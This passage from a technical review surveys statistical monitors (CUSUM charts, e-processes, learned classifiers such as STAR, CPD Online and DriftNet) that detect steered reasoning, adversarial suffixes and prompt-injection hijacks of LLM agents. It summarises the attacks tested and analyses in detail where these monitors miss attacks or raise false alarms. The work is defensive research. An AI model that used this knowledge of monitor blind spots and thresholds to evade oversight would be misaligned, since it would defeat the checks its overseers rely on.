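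They set the threshold using development traces that had reached a correct answer without being cut off. For MATH-500, 3 of 62 such traces (4.8 per cent) raised an alarm. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent. They recalibrated the monitor for Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, and the threshold rose to 47.69. At that threshold, 14 of 299 traces raised an alarm. If the condition held, a threshold that high would mean an average of at least $5 \times 10^{20}$ windows between false alarms. Dependence between windows probably accounts for much of the gap between that figure and the observed alarms, though some traces may have contained real loops and still reached the right answer.

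After an alarm, the system goes back to 64 tokens before the estimated start of the trouble, and the model continues from there under settings that discourage repetition. The table shows results for 500 problems from each set, each run three times.

| | MATH-500 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the monitor | 54.73% | 16.67% |
| Accuracy with the monitor | 56.40% | 16.60% |
| Runs with an alarm | 339 of 1,500 (22.6%) | 69 of 1,500 (4.6%) |
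| Wrong answers corrected | 53 | 2 |
| Right answers lost | 28 | 3 |
| Extra tokens generated | 5.14% | 2.10% |

The gain on MATH-500 is small but unlikely to be chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.47 to 2.80 percentage points. A control that intervened at random places reached 54.60 per cent accuracy, but it intervened in only 9.4 per cent of runs, so the comparison isn't quite fair. In one set of 500 runs, going back a fixed 1,024 tokens gave 56.8 per cent accuracy, while going back to the estimated change point gave 56.2 per cent. Removing the reset at zero also gave 56.2 per cent. These runs therefore provide no evidence that the change-point estimate or the reset improved accuracy.

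On Omni-MATH, alarms were about as common in the test runs (4.6 per cent) as in the healthy development traces (4.7 per cent), even though five-sixths of the test runs ended in a wrong answer. On MATH-500, alarms were more than four times as common in the test runs as in the healthy traces. The monitor seems to have picked up some sign of failure on MATH-500 but almost none on Omni-MATH. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the model failed the harder problems mainly because it lacked the ability to solve them, and less because it fell into loops.

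Accuracy also measures a detector only indirectly, since it depends on what the system does after the alarm. Ettifouri and colleagues had no labels for where the reasoning went wrong, so they could not measure recall or detection delay. Tests on steered traces can measure both, because the experimenter knows which prompts contain an attack and can mark where the planted reasoning begins.

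## What tests on steered reasoning and adversarial prompts found

Park and colleagues tested a CUSUM directly on steered reasoning in January 2026. Their detector, STAR, runs a CUSUM on each token's log-likelihood ratio with and without the prompt, using an allowance of 2, a ten-token warm-up and a threshold of 8.5. They used the same settings for every model and attack.

Starting from zero, a run of $n$ tokens with an average score of $\bar s$ takes the total to the threshold when

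$$n(\bar s - 2) \ge 8.5.$$

To trigger the alarm by itself, a single token would need a score of 10.5, meaning the prompt made it about 36,000 times more likely. Over ten tokens, an average of 2.85 is enough, or about 17 times more likely per token. With the library example's invented scores, "One" raises the total to 4.8, but three predictable words would bring it back to zero, and "catalogue" would then raise it only to 7.1. The alarm therefore depends on the rest of the planted sentence being unlikely too.

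### Four models and three attacks

The test covered Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion and 32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The questions came from GSM8K and ASDiv (arithmetic word problems), CSQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and Letter (joining the last letters of words). Park and colleagues made 500 attempts with each of three attacks. Two attacks corrupted the worked examples, one using a symbol as the trigger and the other a phrase, and the third corrupted the system instruction.

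They report AUROC, recall at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and F1. This last measure combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The table shows each model's F1 range over the 15 combinations of attack and question set.

| Model | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | F1 at the threshold of 8.5 |
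|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.989–1.000 | 99–100% | 0.878–0.993 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.996–1.000 | about 100% | 0.607–0.997 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.752–1.000 | 66–100% | 0.439–0.998 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826–1.000 | 41–100% | 0.608–0.986 |

AUROCs were nearly perfect on the two 8B models but less consistent on the larger ones. The lowest, 0.752, was on Qwen3 32B for Letter with the symbol trigger. Onion, an older method that removes tokens one at a time, reached 0.856 on the same attack.

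On Llama 3.3 70B, Chain-of-Scrutiny, the method that checks the reasoning for consistency, often did better than STAR. These are the results for the system-instruction attack:

| Questions | STAR, AUROC | Chain-of-Scrutiny, AUROC | STAR, recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.896 | 0.991 | 82% |
| ASDiv | 0.945 | 0.997 | 53% |
| CSQA | 0.964 | 0.993 | 75% |
| StrategyQA | 0.996 | 0.893 | 100% |
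| Letter | 1.000 | 0.489 | 100% |

Chain-of-Scrutiny tends to improve as models get larger, presumably because stronger models are better at detecting steps that don't follow. Its performance was close to chance on Letter, where STAR separated the two groups almost perfectly. The two methods fail on different questions, so combining them might work better than using either alone, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

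The attacks also differed in how much evidence they left in the trace. On the two arithmetic sets, the system instruction only made the model change its final number. On the other three sets, it also made the model write a fixed marker or sentence that would be very unlikely without the prompt. The worked-example attacks also made the model repeat their odd trigger in the trace. In the traces that Park and colleagues plot, the total starts to rise at the trigger and peaks at the bad step. The catalogue sentence has no such marker, so it is harder to detect than most of these attacks. STAR's lowest scores under the instruction attack on the 70B model come from the arithmetic sets, but the 8B models had AUROCs of at least 0.989 on the same sets, so the missing marker can't fully explain the low scores.

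### Figures that do not agree

The text and main table in Park and colleagues' paper disagree in several places. According to the text, F1 exceeded 0.9 on all five question sets for both 8B models, but the table has values as low as 0.61 for Qwen3 8B. For the instruction attack on Llama 3.3 70B with GSM8K, F1 is 0.997 in the text and 0.888 in the table. In the text, Qwen3 32B has an unusually low F1 of 0.418 on CSQA, but the table lists 0.960 for that case and 0.418 for Chain-of-Scrutiny on a different model. The results above follow the table.

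The table has errors of its own. For the symbol trigger on Llama 3.3 70B, it gives an AUROC of 0.998 on Letter alongside a recall of 41 per cent at 5 per cent false alarms. Even if the detector caught every remaining attack just past that point, the AUROC could not exceed

$$0.05 \times 0.41 + 0.95 \approx 0.97.$$

On StrategyQA, the same row has an AUROC of 0.827 and a recall of 99 per cent, but that recall requires an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94$. Swapping the two AUROCs makes both pairs possible, so they are probably in the wrong columns. The phrase-trigger row has the same problem, and its GSM8K and ASDiv values also look swapped. If the GSM8K and ASDiv values are swapped for the instruction attack too, the 0.896 belongs to ASDiv and the 0.945 to GSM8K, but Chain-of-Scrutiny would still be ahead on both.

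### One threshold for every model

The lowest F1 in the table, 0.439, is for the instruction attack on Qwen3 32B with ASDiv. The AUROC for the same traces is 0.979, and a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of the normal traces would have caught 92 per cent of the attacks. The scores therefore separated most attacks from normal traces, but 8.5 was the wrong threshold for them. Park and colleagues don't give precision and recall separately at this threshold, so it is unclear whether the low F1 reflects too many false alarms or too many missed attacks.

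The gap between AUROC and F1 is clearest on Qwen3 8B. Under the instruction attack, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.996 on all five question sets, while its F1 was between 0.61 and 0.75. Park and colleagues attribute such gaps to the threshold and suggest calibrating it. However, calibration requires clean samples, and they designed STAR for a defender who has none. In practice, a builder would need a set of normal traces for each model.

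Even a calibrated threshold would not help much if a few normal traces score very high. For Qwen3 32B on ASDiv, recall across the three attacks was 92 to 98 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate but only 9 to 13 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the normal traces must therefore have scored as high as most of the attacks. But on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B kept a recall of 100 per cent at the 1 per cent rate.

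### Harmless prompts that raise the score

Even a few tokens copied from a harmless prompt can set off an alarm. Suppose a customer's question includes a six-digit account number, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens of three digits each, and the trace copies the number after the warm-up. With the question in the input, both tokens have a probability near 1. Without it, all 1,000 possible values of each token are about equally likely, so each token scores $\ln 1000 = 6.9$. After the allowance, the two tokens add 9.8 to the total, which is enough for an alarm with no attack at all. (Copying the number a second time would add little, because it would already be in the trace.)

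The short questions in these tests also contain names and numbers, so the tests partly cover this problem. But the questions include few long identifiers and no contracts, medical records or pages of house rules. A detector that worked on GSM8K could raise many more false alarms in a bank's customer service chats.

An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that ordinary copying can produce high scores. They removed the ten-token warm-up and repeated the test with the symbol trigger. On the Letter task, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.074 for Llama 3 8B and to 0.009 for Qwen3 8B, so normal traces nearly always scored higher than steered ones. Park and colleagues attribute this to the unstable early probabilities that the warm-up is meant to exclude. Traces for this task also copy a word from the question within their first few tokens, which would explain why normal traces scored high but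 not why they scored higher than steered ones.

The choice of harmless traces for the comparison therefore matters a lot, but Park and colleagues do not describe theirs. If the harmless prompts were plain questions and the attack prompts included worked examples or detailed instructions, some of the measured difference could come from that added material. Worked examples set a format, and a trace in that format is more likely when the prompt includes them, whether or not they contain a bad step.

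Three kinds of harmless prompt would make a fairer test:

- the corrupted examples or instruction followed by a question without the trigger, which should produce a normal trace
- clean worked examples that teach an unusual but legitimate rule, such as a company's own way of rounding prices
- questions with long documents full of names, codes and figures that the trace has to copy

The first would show whether STAR detects the bad step or only the prompt around it. The other two would show how often STAR flags honest users who give the model a lot of information.

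### What the running total contributed

Park and colleagues also tested the token scores without the CUSUM. On Llama 3 8B with CSQA, recall at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate dropped from 100 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.787. Single tokens in normal traces evidently scored as high as single tokens in steered ones, and only accumulating the scores separated the two. On StrategyQA and Letter, however, the AUROC was at least 0.998 with or without the CUSUM, perhaps because the planted text there contained individual tokens improbable enough to stand out.

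The same experiment included a fifth model, Ministral 8B, which does not appear in the main table. On this model, the full detector's AUROC was 1.000 on CSQA and StrategyQA and 0.932 on Letter, but only 0.751 and 0.746 on the arithmetic sets GSM8K and ASDiv. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, recall was 23 per cent on GSM8K and 16 per cent on ASDiv. Detection is therefore not always easy on small models, and a builder can't assume that results on one 8B model hold for another.

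Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, had little effect. The AUROC, averaged over the five question sets, stayed above 0.98 at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.4. Park and colleagues also tried an attack designed to exploit the warm-up, with mixed results.

### A chart on the prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues documented their harmless prompts much more carefully. Their detector, CPD Online, runs a CUSUM on the entropy of the user's prompt to find where an adversarial suffix begins.

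The tests used the 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, half from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. The harmless prompts were matched on perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, to the three attack families designed to sound fluent. The six models were the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. All date from 2023 or 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

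For comparison, Alshaalan and Rodrigues divided each prompt into windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens and scored it by the highest average surprisal in any window. They set all thresholds to give the best F1 on four-fifths of the data, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been the test set. The table shows the best window size for each model.

| Model | F1, window | F1, CUSUM | AUROC, window | AUROC, CUSUM |
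|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The CUSUM had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.85. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, because half the prompts were attacks. The CUSUM's F1 varied across the five parts of the data, with a standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.11, so its advantage over windows is convincing on the two Llama models but smaller than this variation on Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5 7B.

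On Llama 2 7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the accumulation and the signal separately:

| Method | F1 with surprisal | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Replacing the highest single-token score with a CUSUM raised F1 by 0.12 to 0.14, whether the signal was entropy or surprisal. Replacing entropy with surprisal raised it by 0.04 to 0.06. The gain from CUSUM supports using running totals, since a fluent suffix seems to raise uncertainty slightly over many tokens. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show the same pattern in their conference slides, where the total climbs abruptly for the oldest family of attacks and gradually for the fluent ones.

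Surprisal's advantage over entropy may not carry over to a reasoning trace, which the model draws from its own predictions.

The detector also performed about as well when the harmless text was less predictable. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with two or three times the perplexity and set new thresholds, the CUSUM's average F1 over the six models stayed near 0.82, while the average for the best windows fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

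### False alarms at the best F1

Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6 per cent of the CUSUM's triggers on Llama 2 7B fell inside the hostile suffix, compared with 17 to 46 per cent for the windows. This is a share of all flagged prompts. The other 20.4 per cent were harmless prompts, and no alarm came before the start of a suffix. The figure is therefore the same as the precision, and together with the F1 of 0.818 it gives the recall:

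$$R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.818 \times 0.796}{1.592 - 0.818} \approx 0.84.$$

The detector caught about 850 of the 1,012 attacks. Since those were 79.6 per cent of the alarms, it must also have flagged about 220, or 22 per cent, of the harmless prompts. The calculation is approximate because the F1 is an average over five tests, while the 79.6 per cent comes from a single overall threshold. A smaller experiment with a different sample of prompts gives the rates directly, and they are similar. With matched perplexity, the CUSUM caught 84 per cent of attacks and flagged 29 per cent of harmless prompts, while windows of 15 tokens caught 82 per cent and flagged 37 per cent.

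A detector that flags a fifth of harmless requests raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking, but operators can still use it to choose which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier.

All of the correct alarms fell inside the suffix, which is useful for finding the hostile text. A CUSUM has an advantage on this measure because it accumulates evidence over time and rarely fires too early. The measure does not show how close the detector's estimate of the starting point was to the true one.

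When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one of the five attack families and then tested on that family, F1 fell sharply and the CUSUM lost its advantage over windows. The CUSUM averaged 0.47 and the best windows averaged 0.48. Most of the fall comes from the lower ratio of attacks to harmless prompts. If the detector still caught 84 per cent of attacks and flagged 22 per cent of harmless prompts, a family of 200 attacks would give 168 correct alarms and about 220 false ones, and F1 would be 0.57 with no loss of detection ability. The remaining gap may reflect real difficulty with unfamiliar attacks.

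The scores are far from the textbook case of independent, normally distributed values centered on zero. The slides give a threshold of 43.9 for Llama 2 7B, with no allowance. In the textbook case, a harmless prompt of 150 tokens would reach that threshold less than once in a thousand times, but the observed false-alarm rate was hundreds of times higher.

Correlation between tokens probably explains part of the difference, and skewness may explain more. Alshaalan and Rodrigues centre the scores on the median entropy of the system prompt, but a right-skewed distribution usually has a mean above its median, so the total can drift upwards even on normal text. An average excess of 0.3 per token would take the total to 43.9 in about 146 tokens. Longer prompts would then get higher scores because of their length.

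Length may have helped the detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length, and each attack was a request with extra text added. A negative allowance of −0.5, which adds half a point at every token, raised F1 on all six models. On Vicuna 7B, F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.85, while an allowance of 0.5 lowered it to 0.71, below the best window's score. This pattern would be expected if the detector was partly responding to prompt length, though a weak shift spread over many tokens could also produce it. Comparing the attacks with harmless prompts of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

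### Labelling each step of an agent's work

Agents leave a different kind of record, in which each step consists of a short thought, a tool call with its arguments, and an observation, such as the text of an email. The observation may contain an injection.

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) built a set of 12,536 such records, with each of the 71,024 steps labeled as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the records and their labels according to fixed rules for each category.

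| Category | Records | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | Ordinary tasks |
| Attacked | 5,536 | The agent follows the injected instruction for at least one step |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent meets an injection and refuses it |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Legitimate content that resembles an attack |

The hard negatives test the problem that Park and colleagues left open. In one, an email asks the reader to forward a document to the company's own audit address, and a later message mentions a payment to a supplier. Words such as "audit" and "transfer" are poor evidence of an attack, because at least one of 26 suspicious terms appears in 97 per cent of the hard negatives but in only 71 per cent of the attacked records.

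Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama 3.3 70B review its own output, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. The researchers then read 1,200 records themselves and found 99.6 per cent correctly labelled, which suggests that the model's rejections were mostly mistakes. A monitor that judges meaning can evidently also have a very high false-alarm rate, at least when it is a general-purpose model like the one they used.

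The attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent complies for one or two steps and then recovers. In a delayed execution, the agent continues with the user's task, takes a single hijacked step and then returns to normal. A CUSUM would suit the first pattern well but the third poorly, because the evidence in the third lasts for only one step.

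In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a sequence model on these records. A fixed language encoder turns each step into a list of 768 numbers. Four more numbers indicate whether the step's arguments include email addresses or web links, and whether those lie outside the user's organisation and contacts. A small transformer with about 1.8 million trained parameters processes all the steps together and outputs one verdict for the record and one label for each step.

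Unlike a control chart, DriftNet learns from labelled attacks rather than from a reference of normal behaviour. It also uses later steps to interpret earlier ones, so it works best on a finished record. It was trained on 9,081 records and tested once on 1,722 others from different task templates. The baseline is a simple classifier that uses six surface features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious words.

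| Test records | Number | Flagged by surface features | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Benign | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Failed attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

The detector's F1 score was 0.983, and it identified the exact injection point in 98.7 per cent of attacked records. It missed 12 attacks, eight of which were delayed executions. In nine of the 12, the observation labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so some of the misses are probably due to errors in the data.

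The results on these records are impressive but may not carry over to real agents. The rules for generating the data required the thoughts after a successful injection to show that the agent believed it. An agent that recovered had to state what had been wrong, and one that refused had to explain why. These refusals averaged 54 words, while ordinary thoughts averaged about 79 characters. Each failed attack was therefore marked by an unusually long refusal, which may explain why DriftNet labelled all 218 correctly. The records show open steering by design, but a real agent might follow an injection without saying so in its thoughts.

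The data have other shortcuts. Because of how the researchers generated the records, most of the invented users outside the email tasks appear in only one category. Looking up a user's category in the training data was enough on its own to identify attacked records with 86.9 per cent accuracy on DriftNet's test split. DriftNet's text encoder receives the names and addresses, so it could have learned some of these associations. About 29 per cent of the injections also name an address at the same fictitious domain. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that knowing the user would not reveal which step was hijacked, so the step labels are stronger evidence than the overall verdict. But injections nearly always occur at the second or third step, which also makes them easier to locate.

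They recommend replacing the names with placeholders and keeping all of some users' records out of the training data. They have not yet tested DriftNet this way, on records from another model, or on real agents.

### Short traces and artificial traffic

None of these tests used long traces from current reasoning models or production traffic. The traces in Park and colleagues' experiments were short, judging by the amount of computation they report. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the 3 trillion operations they report for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K correspond to about 190 tokens. The same estimate gives about 70 tokens for StrategyQA. The agent records in *AgentDrift* have between 3 and 11 steps.

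False alarms become more likely as traces get longer, and a trace of 5,000 tokens might also contain false starts, repeated checks and quotations from documents, which each affect the scores differently. STAR's total usually returns to zero between such passages, so its false-alarm rate may rise more slowly than that of CPD Online, which has no allowance. Measuring how fast it rises requires tests on long normal traces.

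Some newer designs look for evidence over longer stretches. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* describes a detector that divides a trace into sentences and records the model's probabilities for each possible answer after every sentence. For each span of sentences, it compares the total entropy of the tokens with how far the answer probabilities moved between the start and the end. It has to check each span separately, rather than keep a running total, because the movements over individual sentences do not add up to the movement over the whole span. The attacks in this paper come from poisoned training data, not from a steering prompt.

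*Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) instead applies a CUSUM to prompt injections that build up slowly, where no single message may look suspicious enough to flag. It charts events in a longer interaction, which could help detect an attacker who steers an agent a little at a time. Finding a single planted sentence inside a trace would also require a chart on tokens.

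## Setting the threshold when attacks are rare

Half of the prompts in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's main test were attacks, but real traffic probably contains far fewer. Suppose a service handles a million traces, including 100 steered by attacks. A detector that catches all 100 but has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate also flags about 50,000 normal traces. A reviewer would then have to read about 500 flagged traces, on average, to find one attack.

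If $\pi$ is the share of traces that are steered, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}.$$

With one attack in 10,000 traces, $R/F$ has to be about 10,000 before half of the alarms are real. A detector with perfect recall then needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, and one that catches half of the attacks needs 0.005 per cent. Published detectors are a long way from that ratio:

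| Detector | $R/F$ | Real alarms at one attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CPD Online, Llama 2 7B | 4 | 0.04% |
| LR-C, for hijacked agents | 4 | 0.04% |
| DistilBERT, for prompt injection | 39 | 0.4% |
| DriftNet, on ordinary benign records | 65 | 0.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3, for prompt injection | 75 | 0.7% |
| STAR, Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | 100 | 1% |
| Needed for half the alarms to be real | 10,000 | 50% |

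The tests behind these ratios differ too much to rank the detectors. STAR might also do better at a stricter threshold than the one used here, which gives a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

The two prompt-injection detectors come from the benchmark *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which gives their precision at several ratios of harmless prompts to attacks. The same DeBERTa-v3 detector had a precision of 0.893 with nine harmless prompts per attack and 0.070 with 999.

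LR-C, from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), had an AUROC of 0.879, but it gave 12.2 false alerts for every real one when 2 per cent of the records were attacks. Its false-alert rate was 12 per cent on ordinary benign records, 22 per cent on failed attacks and 39 per cent on hard negatives. If it catches 80 per cent of attacks, its precision at 2 per cent prevalence is about 12 per cent when all the harmless records are ordinary benign ones and about 4 per cent when they are all hard negatives.

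Language models that judge meaning also lose precision when attacks are rare. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), GPT-4.1 looked for hidden manipulation in the output of other models. Its precision was high when manipulation was common but collapsed when manipulated cases made up 5 per cent of the total.

### How many normal traces to collect

Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low takes a lot of normal traces. If the true rate is $F$, the chance of seeing no alarm in $n$ independent normal traces is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

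$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; F \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate of 0.01 per cent needs 29,956 normal traces without a single alarm.

| Normal traces, no alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Real alarms at that rate, with perfect recall and one attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,012 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 25% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
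| 300,000 | 0.001% | 91% |

Even if CPD Online had flagged none of its 1,012 harmless prompts, the result would have been compatible with 3,000 false alarms per million.

A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,400 traces for the same claim, and two raise it to about 63,000. The traces also have to be a random sample of the traffic. Thirty thousand traces from a few hundred templates contain much less information than thirty thousand independent traces, because traces from one template tend to pass or fail together.

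### What each guarantee covers

A builder can set the threshold from held-out traces, from a mathematical bound on the evidence, or from an average run length. These methods control different quantities.

A threshold from held-out traces depends on the highest chart total in each of $n$ normal traces. Let $k$ be the number of these maxima above a candidate threshold $h$. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a method called conformal risk control to language-model monitors. It selects the most sensitive threshold for which

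$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target false-alarm rate. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average runs over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. A target of 0.01 per cent needs at least 9,999 normal traces, with none above the threshold.

A builder has only one calibration set, and the false-alarm rate it gives can exceed the average over all such sets. If the builder uses 9,999 traces and sets the threshold at the highest of their maxima, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 0.01 per cent is $(1-0.0001)^{9999}$, or 37 per cent.

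The high-probability version addresses this by guaranteeing

$$P\big(F(h) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, at most one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the target. A 0.01 per cent target then needs 29,956 traces, the same number the rule of three gives. With about 47,400 traces, the builder can set the threshold at the second-highest maximum, which makes the detector slightly more sensitive.

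An e-process can avoid calibration traces altogether if the builder knows how normal measurements behave. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, at each token, stakes part of it on the trace being steered. The odds must be such that the bettor cannot expect a profit from a normal trace, whenever the betting stops. The bettor's wealth $M_t$ is then an e-process, and an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives

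$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ per cent, the alarm threshold is 10,000, and at most one normal trace in 10,000 is expected to reach it. If more did, a bettor who stopped at the threshold would have more than one unit on average, which the odds rule out. The bound holds for traces of any length, even if the tokens depend on one another.

A natural choice for the wealth is the likelihood ratio between steered and normal text. In the earlier example of a shift by one standard deviation, each steered token adds 0.5 nats of evidence on average, so if a trace is steered from the start, the wealth reaches 10,000 (9.2 nats) after about 18 tokens. But each normal token subtracts 0.5 nats on average. If the steering starts after 100 normal tokens, it takes about 100 steered tokens to bring the wealth back to its starting value.

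A CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting at zero, but the reset invalidates Ville's bound. The bettor can instead split the initial money equally among all the tokens where steering could start, which keeps the bound valid but modestly delays detection. With 5,000 possible starting tokens, one share has to grow by a factor of $5{,}000 \times 10{,}000$, or 17.7 nats, which takes about 35 steered tokens.

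The likelihood ratio in STAR does not meet the condition for an e-process. On normal traces, the average of $e^{s_t-k}$, where $k$ is the allowance, would have to be at most 1 at every token, given the text so far. Each piece of the copied account number in the earlier example scored 6.9. With STAR's allowance of 2, each piece contributes $e^{4.9}$, or about 134, so one such token in every hundred would raise the average above 1.

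A guarantee on the average run length is weaker than either bound on the false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues use an e-detector, a statistic that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping rule $\tau$ on normal data. At an alarm with threshold $1/\alpha$, the left side is at least $1/\alpha$, so the average run length is too. To build such a statistic, they start a new bet at every observation and add up the wealth from all of them. The new money keeps arriving on normal data, so the total eventually crosses any threshold by chance.

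A guarantee of a long average run length does not rule out frequent early false alarms. A chart that flags half of all normal traces at the first token and runs for a million tokens on the rest has an average run length of about 500,000. The earlier conversion from run lengths to false-alarm rates excluded such cases by assuming that run lengths are approximately exponential.

Zhou and colleagues' guarantee is also only approximate for a finite calibration set. They estimate an average from past texts, and any error in it affects every later bet, so they can prove control of the run length only as the calibration set grows without limit.

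### Sequential tests against a single threshold

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) combines an e-process with a calibrated threshold to detect early that an agent's work will end in a wrong answer. After each action, a verifier scores the work so far, and the e-valuator turns the sequence of scores into an alarm in three steps.

1. On one part of the calibration data, it trains a classifier for each step $t$. The classifier estimates the chance $g_t$ of a correct final answer from all the scores up to that step.
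2. It converts this estimate into a likelihood ratio,

$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\times\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the overall share of correct answers.

3. On the rest of the data, it records the highest $M_t$ in each successful run and takes a threshold from these maxima, using the high-probability method.

The last step is necessary because $M_t$ is only an estimate. If the true likelihood ratio were known, the threshold $1/\alpha$ would be valid without calibration. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a randomised variant of that threshold, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the target on four of their six datasets. The table shows results for a target rate of 40 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

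| Method | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used as a probability | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Making the verifier's probabilities accurate would not have solved the problem in the first row. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, applied here to 100,000 runs, the verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.5 per cent chance of success, and 495 of them succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50 per cent chance, and 500 succeed. Both probabilities are correct, but a rule that flags every run with a chance below 1 per cent would flag 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50 per cent.

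The e-valuator also saved computing time. On MATH, with a 30 per cent target, it flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. The e-valuator paper's calibration method works for any statistic computed from the scores so far, so a builder can apply it to the highest CUSUM total in a trace.

A few hundred calibration runs were enough for these experiments, but their false-alarm targets were far looser than 0.01 per cent. Sadhuka and colleagues assign nine-tenths of the overall false-alarm budget to the rate itself and one-tenth to the chance of a bad calibration set. With that split, an overall budget of 0.01 per cent would require about 128,000 successful runs.

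In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the likelihood ratio was worth the added complexity. Their simpler monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a single calibrated threshold. They compared it with two versions of the e-valuator on mathematics problems from MATH, using answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90 per cent, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26 per cent. The verifier was a model trained to score each step of a solution.

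With the high-probability calibration, the single threshold caught about as many wrong answers as the calibrated version of e-valuator, a sequential test. The e-valuator version with the $1/\alpha$ threshold caught the most at strict targets, but on Mistral-7B it exceeded the targets of 5 and 10 per cent. The single threshold usually raised alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than either version of e-valuator.

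The speed comparison slightly favours the simple monitor, because Schirmer and colleagues measured each method's delay only on the wrong answers it caught. The e-valuators caught more wrong answers in some settings, and the evidence in those extra cases may have appeared late.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on single thresholds. In the HotpotQA test, a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score caught less than half as many wrong answers as the e-valuator. That verifier was a general-purpose language model that stated a probability in words, whereas the one in the MATH comparison was trained for the task. Accumulating scores may help more when each score is vague than when one bad step gets a clearly low score. This would fit STAR's results on everyday questions, where single tokens were nearly useless and the running total worked well.

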